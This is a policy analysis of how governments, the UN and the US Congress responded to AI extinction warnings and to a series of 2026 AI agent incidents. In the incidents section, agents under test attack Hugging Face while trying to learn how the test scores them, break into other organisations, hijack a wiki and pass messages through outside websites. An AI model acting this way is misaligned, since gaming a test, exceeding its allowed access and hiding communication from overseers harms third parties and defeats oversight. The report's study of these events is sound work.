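The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, a date that had been in the law since 2024. McNeil (2026) reported in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* that the Commission was adding 38 people to its AI Office, who can interview companies' staff during investigations, and that it could fine firms or shut them out of the EU market. The headline suggests a reaction to that summer's attacks by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents, which may have affected how urgently the Commission uses its powers but not when it got them. CERNAI, a research centre at the University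 of Pavia, reports that Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament have signed an open letter asking the Commission to use those powers fully.

### The Security Council in 2023 and 2026

Less than two weeks after the extinction statement was released, Guterres responded that scientists and experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on par with the risk of nuclear war" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). His claim went further than the signatories' own. Fisher and Severini object that he presented one side of a deeply divided field as the view of experts in general. He used the warning to support proposals for governing AI worldwide.

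The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI on 18 July 2023. Lederer (2023) reports in *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted* that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the world couldn't rely on a handful of companies to guarantee the safety of systems nobody fully understood. He thought the most useful next step was to develop ways of testing these systems. Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the Council that AI carried a risk of human extinction in both the near and long term.

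The UN Security Council discussed AI again in 2024 and 2025, and the General Assembly created its scientific panel. On 23 September 2026, the Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026).

| | July 2023 | September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chair | James Cleverly, United Kingdom | Jean-Noël Barrot, France |
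| Company speakers | Jack Clark | Amodei, Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face |
| Main evidence | What AI might do | What AI agents had done that summer |
| United States | Warned against using AI to censor or repress people | Opposed any global governance structure |
| China | AI must not become a "runaway horse" | Called for closer cooperation and emergency response |
| Binding decision | None | None |

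Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman told it that "we could lose control of the future to AI". The remarks reporters quoted contain no dates or probabilities. Amodei's requests were more specific than Clark's had been. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that he asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better ways to verify the results, and an international system for reporting serious incidents.

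Bengio went further and called for licences for frontier AI. He rejected the companies' argument that competition prevented them from slowing down, saying that the race was "the product of choices". He also told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". The scientific panel he co-chairs had been more reserved in July, when it placed self-improving AI in the long term. But Bengio was talking partly about a different danger, agents breaking into other organisations' computers, which had already happened.

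Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said the heads of AI companies were warning governments not to rely on them to prevent disaster. "We cannot ignore them because they are right," he added. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) reports that he promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 and to seek a single set of global standards. His government still had no bill to impose such standards on companies in Britain.

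Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, heard the same speeches and said that worries about control were no reason to pause development or create new global governance. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Indian Express, also quotes him as saying, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." Sunak had made much the same argument in 2023 against hurrying to legislate. But Sunak wanted governments to work towards a shared understanding of the risks, while Kratsios wanted each country to build its own expertise and exchange good practice.

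His refusal effectively ruled out a binding decision. A Security Council resolution can oblige every UN member to act. One in 2004 required countries to pass laws against terrorists obtaining weapons of mass destruction, and Amodei's proposed ban on AI-designed biological weapons could work in a similar way. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France, so the United States alone can block it. Faster procedures wouldn't remove the veto, though the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, has blamed procedures that date from "an era of telegrams".

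China's ambassador, Fu Cong, sounded more willing. He wanted better regulation and cross-border cooperation, and said that countries should attach "equal importance to development and security". He did not say which limits China would accept on its own developers. Another difficulty is that safeguards that block attackers can also hinder defenders. Delangue said that Hugging Face had used a Chinese model to defend itself against the July attack because comparable American tools were more restricted.

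### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, which build most of the leading models, made a separate and smaller agreement. Before Trump hosted Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security, according to Reuters' *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for such incidents and a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China's statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned to meet again by November.

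The channel resembles the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban missile crisis. It could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. It doesn't limit what either country builds, which is probably why Trump could accept it two days after he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

### Warnings, incidents, industry and diplomacy

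The warnings are the most likely cause of the decisions of 2023. No AI system had yet done anything like the attacks of 2026, and three leaders cited the same 22-word statement when explaining why they wanted to act. The Bletchley summit, the safety institute and the scientific report all followed within months. But ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, and ministers might have wanted a summit on such a striking technology even if nobody had mentioned extinction, though its subject would probably have been different.

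Incidents became more important in 2026. Speakers at the Security Council could point to agents that had escaped their tests, and the American and Chinese governments chose incidents as the subject of their first AI channel. The summer's attacks plausibly influenced that choice, because governments rarely agree to report something they think will never happen, but they didn't soften American opposition to global rules.

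Governments that heard the same evidence responded very differently, and industrial strategy explains more of the difference than warnings and incidents do. Miliband and Kratsios listened to Amodei in the same room and reached opposite conclusions. The United States leads in AI and expects to lose that lead if AI is regulated. Europe is well behind and wants to catch up, so its leaders often regulate and promote AI at the same time. In August 2026 von der Leyen urged European businesses to embrace AI to make up for the continent's loss of economic power, according to The National (2026). A short timeline can strengthen the case for either regulating or promoting AI, because a government that expects very powerful AI in two years has reason both to restrain the companies building it and to make sure that some of those companies are domestic.

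Britain and France have few companies at the frontier of AI, but they can gain influence by hosting summits and chairing the Security Council. Convening meetings is also less risky than passing a law that might antagonize the US government or drive investors elsewhere. This may be why international meetings on AI have produced many declarations but few obligations.

### Whether extinction framing helped

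Supporters of extinction framing can point out that few heads of government had discussed the loss of human control in public before May 2023. A year later, Britain had an institute to test for it, the International AI Safety Report had a section on it, and the EU had written it into law. A campaign only about biased algorithms would have had difficulty getting Amodei, Altman and the Chinese ambassador into the same meeting.

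Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) thinks this success served the companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, he compares them with tobacco firms, which avoided regulation by asking for more evidence of harm. In his account, AI executives instead drew attention to enormous future dangers, which made discrimination and deepfakes look minor and suggested that only the companies could control what they had made. He notes that European Commission documents from 2021 listed no risk of societal collapse, and that von der Leyen praised the industry's voluntary rules seconds after mentioning extinction.

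The history of the AI Act only partly supports him. The binding rules for the most capable models came after von der Leyen's speech, and they apply to the companies that signed the extinction statement. The most serious attempt to remove those rules came in November 2023 from France, Germany and Italy, which preferred codes of conduct. They argued on grounds of competitiveness, not extinction risk, and wanted to protect European start-ups such as Mistral from regulation.

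Later decisions fit his view better. In 2025 Kyle told the British institute not to work on bias. In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's main duties to December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI built into products, so a job applicant whom an algorithm wrongly rejects has to wait longer for protection. Enforcement against the makers of the largest models, however, began on time. The Commission said it postponed the duties because technical standards weren't ready and businesses needed simpler rules, so extinction warnings may have had nothing to do with the delay.

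Whether these policies favour large firms depends on their design. At Bletchley, ministers relied on companies to volunteer their models for testing, which gave those companies access to ministers and required little of them. The EU's threshold puts the heaviest duties on big developers and spares small ones. The effect of Bengio's licences would depend on where governments set the threshold. Training a model with 10²⁵ calculations costs more than $10 million at typical rental prices for AI chips, so few start-ups would need a licence at that level. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up with better training methods, many more start-ups would need one, and they would find the lawyers harder to afford than large companies would.

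## How the United States government responded

In 2023, the president of the United States placed legal duties on the companies building the most powerful AI models. His successor cancelled them on his first day in office. The United States rejected global AI rules at the UN Security Council in September 2026, and by December Congress had not replaced the cancelled duties.

### The hearings and executive order of 2023

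On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the Statement on AI Risk, Sam Altman asked a Senate subcommittee to create an agency that would license the most capable AI models. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's 2015 statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal immediately suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs, and Altman replied about jobs rather than extinction.

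Dario Amodei gave the same subcommittee his warning about biological weapons in July, when he testified alongside Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. That autumn Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine private forums on AI, including one on "doomsday scenarios". In a plan published the following May, he and three colleagues called for at least $32 billion a year for AI research and development. They left most decisions about safety rules to Senate committees, and no such rules became law.

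On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI, which didn't need Congress's approval. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require developers to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to share the results of their safety tests. No publicly known model had used that much computing power. The order cited fraud, discrimination, lost jobs and threats to national security. It also covered models that might evade human control through deception, but it didn't mention extinction or estimate when a catastrophe might happen.

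The expert warnings were only one influence on Biden. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press that the president had seen fake AI images of himself and learned about voice cloning. Reed also said that a *Mission: Impossible* film about a rogue AI had given Biden more to worry about.

### The reversal of 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Republicans had promised to revoke it in their platform the previous summer, so new evidence about the risk doesn't explain the decision.

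Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris AI summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and that the future of AI was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". According to *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), the administration's message at Paris and similar events was that global regulation was an attack on American companies.

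In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat of the New York Times that he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity by 2030. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Officials in the scenario's worse ending keep developing AI for much the same reason. The scenario evidently didn't persuade Vance that slowing down was safer than racing.

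The Trump administration still addressed some catastrophic risks. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for more screening of orders for genetic material. Trump's later Executive Order 14409 ruled out mandatory licences for new models but included national security measures, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

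Republicans in Congress also tried to pass a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* quotes his reason, that AI was advancing "too head-spinningly fast". He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years. This is one of the few cases of someone using a timeline to argue against a particular clause of a bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, but Senator Marsha Blackburn, who proposed removing it, was mainly worried about children and musicians.

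### California, New York and Illinois

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed a milder one, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It largely follows California's law but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident.

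Illinois has passed laws on more everyday harms from AI. A 2024 law forbids employers to use AI in ways that discriminate, and a 2025 law prohibits using AI to provide therapy.

California and New York passed their laws before any of the break-ins of 2026, so legislators don't need an incident to act on catastrophic risk. Neither law depends on a forecast of when a catastrophe will happen. Both mostly require companies to disclose information. Disclosure requirements are easier to pass than limits on what companies build, but they are also easier to satisfy without changing how a company operates. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53 while keeping a separate one that it treats as its real policy.

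California went further in September 2026 by enacting rules for independent auditors of AI products, a measure OpenAI supported, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom then ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. The Associated Press's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* describes his order as one of several proposals from possible presidential candidates who wanted to show that they took AI seriously.

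### The agent incidents of 2026

METR found that about 700 of OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents joined the July attack on Hugging Face. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test would score them. That aim is much less sinister than seizing power, but it isn't reassuring, because an ordinary test had led them to attack another company. OpenAI took at least a week to discover that its own agents were responsible.

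Anthropic then announced at the end of July that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to Stan, OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German wiki for two months, and six research groups reported in September that the agents had used at least ten other websites to pass messages. Meta also acknowledged an incident, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders.

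None of the companies reported any deaths. The incidents are good evidence that developers could fail to contain their agents and not notice for days or weeks. They are much weaker evidence about extinction, which would require agents that people couldn't stop even after noticing them.

### The kill-switch bill

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) cites two incidents as reasons for the bill. One is the attack on Hugging Face. In the other, according to the sponsors, two Anthropic models were so good at hacking that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to shut them down. The announcement gives no date for any future harm and mentions extinction only in a supporting quotation from the campaign group ControlAI.

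The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut off their systems. The homeland security secretary could order a company to do so after deciding that a serious incident had occurred. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and go to a federal appeals court within 60 days, but asking for reconsideration wouldn't suspend the order.

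A company that ignored an order would face a fine of up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion in 2025, or $55 million a day, so a large company could afford to disobey for a while. But the attorney general could also take the company to court.

The bill excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI could argue that the bill doesn't cover the incident its sponsors cited. The government could answer that the exemption is for controlled environments, and that Hugging Face's computers were not part of one.

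### Congress after the researchers' warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation on 8 September, and Evan Hubinger's public support for him, drew a much faster reaction. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for action. Most were Democrats, but Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) reports that Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session on AI and that Ted Cruz, then chair of the responsible Senate committee, pointed to legislation on "catastrophic risks". Josh Hawley, another Republican senator, had written to OpenAI demanding details of the Hugging Face attack.

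WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the main proposals. The Frontier Act, from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Stop Rogue AI Act would call for guidelines from the government's standards agency on tracking and controlling AI agents. Its sponsors cited the Hugging Face attack.

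In the Senate, Cruz was negotiating with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that they were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Reuters could not determine what would count as reasonable. If that meant whatever leading companies already did, the duty would change very little. One version would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on some of the same risks.

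Bernie Sanders and the House Democrat Greg Casar made the strictest proposal, a permanent ban on superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Their bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and it includes prison sentences of up to 20 years.

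Sanders and Casar's *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* uses very broad definitions. It includes any system that matches or exceeds human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which is closer to what others call AGI. The formally introduced version refers to AI that surpasses people in most fields. According to The Standard, the House version defines advanced AI as a system trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the same threshold as in the EU's AI Act. The EU lets developers keep working on such models, but the Sanders-Casar bill would forbid them even to fine-tune one during the pause.

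Some members wanted a new committee before any new law. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Lieu had privately suggested one to Democratic leaders. Solender reports that the idea had wide support, though some members feared it would take work away from existing committees.

The House had four days left in session before the election. Its Republican leaders scheduled a bill about data centres, and Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation couldn't be rushed. Many Democrats were already talking about AI as an issue for 2027. A member who took Coxon's "end of the decade" literally would have had little reason to wait, but most members could not act without the leadership.

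One senior Democrat told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions like that" usually undermine their own credibility. The same member supported a select committee because it would save other committees from training their own staff in AI. This is only one anonymous opinion, but it shows that a warning can put off a lawmaker who agrees that Congress should learn more about AI. An experiment that only counts how many offices click on a link would not detect this reaction.

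### Whether the warnings or the incidents came first

The dates of these events rule out some simple explanations.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Late June | Moran introduces a bill on reporting AI incidents |
| 13 July | Date on Lieu's draft of the kill-switch bill |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 23 July | Lieu and Moran introduce the kill-switch bill |
| 3 September | Sanders and Casar announce their ban |
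| 8 September | Coxon announces his resignation |
| 9 September | Sponsors announce the Stop Rogue AI Act |
| 23 and 24 September | Sanders and Casar introduce their ban |

The attack on Hugging Face can't have prompted the kill-switch bill, because Lieu's draft predates the first public news of the attack by three days. Moran's bill, described in Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), is older still. The attack gave the sponsors a much better argument for something they already wanted. In August, Lieu said that the hacks were adding urgency, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

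Coxon's warning can't have prompted the proposed ban either, since it came five days after the ban was announced. Sanders had wanted to slow AI down for months, but his reasons had changed. Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that Sanders talked mainly about jobs in December 2025. His March 2026 bill to stop data centre construction, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), began with experts' warnings of catastrophe. In September he and Casar cited the agents' break-ins and the possibility of AI-designed weapons killing tens of millions of people.

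Coxon and his colleagues probably caused many of the statements members made that week. Several members cited the warnings, and nothing else that happened in those three days explains the burst of statements. But the earlier incidents had made members more receptive, and Coxon might have had a smaller effect a year earlier. Nobody can separate the effect of the warnings from that of the incidents, because there is no comparable Congress that heard Coxon but hadn't heard of Hugging Face.

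This fits the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 argument that advocates often develop proposals first and then wait for a problem that makes politicians want them. If he was right, warnings and incidents affect when a bill gets attention more than they affect its contents.

### How large a catastrophe has to be

Legislators have set the level of harm far below extinction.

| Measure | Harm or system it covers | Status in December 2026 |
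| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Amended version starts in January |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | A proposal |
| AI Kill Switch Act | At least 10 deaths, $100 million in damage, or loss of control | Not passed |
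| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | AI that surpasses people or could destroy or disempower humanity | Not passed |

The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold for a catastrophe is 10% of the world's population, or about 800 million people, which is 16 million times California's figure. Low thresholds let people who disagree about extinction vote for the same law, so a vote for "catastrophic risk" legislation is almost no evidence of whether the legislator believes the extinction warnings.

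A law that applies only after people have died would be useless against a first disaster that killed everyone. The kill-switch bill partly avoids this problem by also covering systems that resist shutdown or hide what they are doing, even if they have caused no damage. Anthropic's draft would let the government act before anyone died, but only if the risk was imminent and a federal judge in Washington agreed, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

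### The White House's answer

Trump said on 10 September that he wasn't worried about AI causing human extinction. Four days later he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also dismissed the executives' request for regulation by asking when the leaders of an industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. But if he was right about the rules' effect, their request was evidence that they were sincere and not just trying to sell their products.

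The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dismissed the extinction warnings as fear of data centres and of change. He thought competition, cooperation within the industry and open communication with the government could deal with the risks. The Korea Daily notes that the Pentagon was in a legal dispute with Anthropic, which it had labelled a supply chain risk, and was moving its classified work to other companies. Michael therefore had a reason unrelated to extinction risk to doubt Anthropic's researchers, though he may still be right.

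Trump also argued that existing laws already gave the government enough power over technology companies. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic's models gives this some support because it showed that officials could stop a dangerous product without a new law. Lieu concluded from the same case that existing laws were not enough. Export law is not well suited to stopping dangerous products, and it might not help with a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

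On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding". It isn't legally binding, so a company couldn't be fined for breaking it, though it would risk embarrassment.

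The accord came two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. Pressure from Congress and the companies may have changed his mind a little. He may also have wanted a voluntary agreement so that he could argue against a compulsory one.

On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". Such an office can coordinate departments and use powers that Congress has granted, but it can't make AI companies do anything the law doesn't require.

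### The November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts their majorities at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote.

That isn't a mandate to prevent extinction, because the question combined AI with data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity bills or noise. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) describes a campaign about the cost of living and corruption, and doesn't list AI among the defining issues.

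Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the select committee to protect their own jurisdiction, as Solender's sources had predicted. Members of both parties instead formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which can advise Congress during an incident but has no formal powers. Trahan was rewriting the Frontier Act without Obernolte's agreement to add audits of recursive self-improvement and override only state laws weaker than the federal law.

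### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

In the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that no particular incident prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, so investors don't seem to have regarded the delay as very costly.

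Amodei's proposals for legislation matter more, because they would bind his competitors too. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* lists five: risk assessments whenever a company starts to train or internally use a new frontier model, mandatory testing, employee-level access for evaluators, a limit on the speed of self-improvement, and a power to block models that pass certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He did not specify those levels. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) quotes his view that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further.

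Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one, except for safety work. Over the six generations of models in Häggström's example, these waits would total 12 to 18 months, close to the "extra year or two" Amodei had asked for in September. Under Anthropic's voluntary rule, they would total 84 days. The real delay would be shorter than the total wait because researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime.

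Casar replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published an essay that proposed limiting how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. The heads of two leading AI companies were now asking for restrictions that the U.S. president had said he didn't want.

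### Sanders's national emergency

On 2 December Sanders told the Senate that AI was "a national emergency". His statement had no legal effect, because only the president can declare an emergency under the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A declaration would let the president use powers that Congress has already written into other laws, but it wouldn't ban superintelligence. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* described the speech as a call for Trump to act, but the passages it quotes are demands on Congress.

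Sanders cited the risk of extinction, including Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20%. He also raised jobs, privacy, children, opposition to data centres, recent failures in banking and air travel, and an OpenAI agent's reported hack of Australia's healthcare system, according to Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*. He gave no year for extinction but, according to Common Dreams (2026), said that most scientists think AI could become smarter than people "in the very near future". That claim depends heavily on the word "could", since the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 didn't think machines were likely to outperform people at every task until about 2042.

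Common Dreams also reported that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models because it feared losing control of them. The company had actually delayed training one model, and Amodei had rejected a halt in the same essay.

### The votes a law would need

Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when the old Congress ends in early January, and Sanders plans to reintroduce his then. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats will need at least four Republican votes. Trump could veto the bill if it passed, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat voted to override, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

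Trump has said he will become "Mr. Veto" but will probably make deals at some point. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours and wants much stronger AI rules, thinks 60 votes are achievable but 67 would be very hard to get. He suggests attaching smaller measures to bills the president can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill, and using hearings to question company staff under oath.

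The defence bill was already the most likely place for new AI provisions in December, but those provisions concerned the sale of advanced chips to China. Lau and colleagues attribute much of the provisions' momentum to a scandal involving the head of Nvidia. House leaders of both parties supported adding the chip restrictions, which members can agree on even if they disagree about the risk of extinction.

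Wiblin guesses that overcoming a veto on stronger rules would take another event at least as shocking as the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation. He wants people to draft the legislation now so that it's ready when such an event happens, as Lieu's kill-switch bill was in July.
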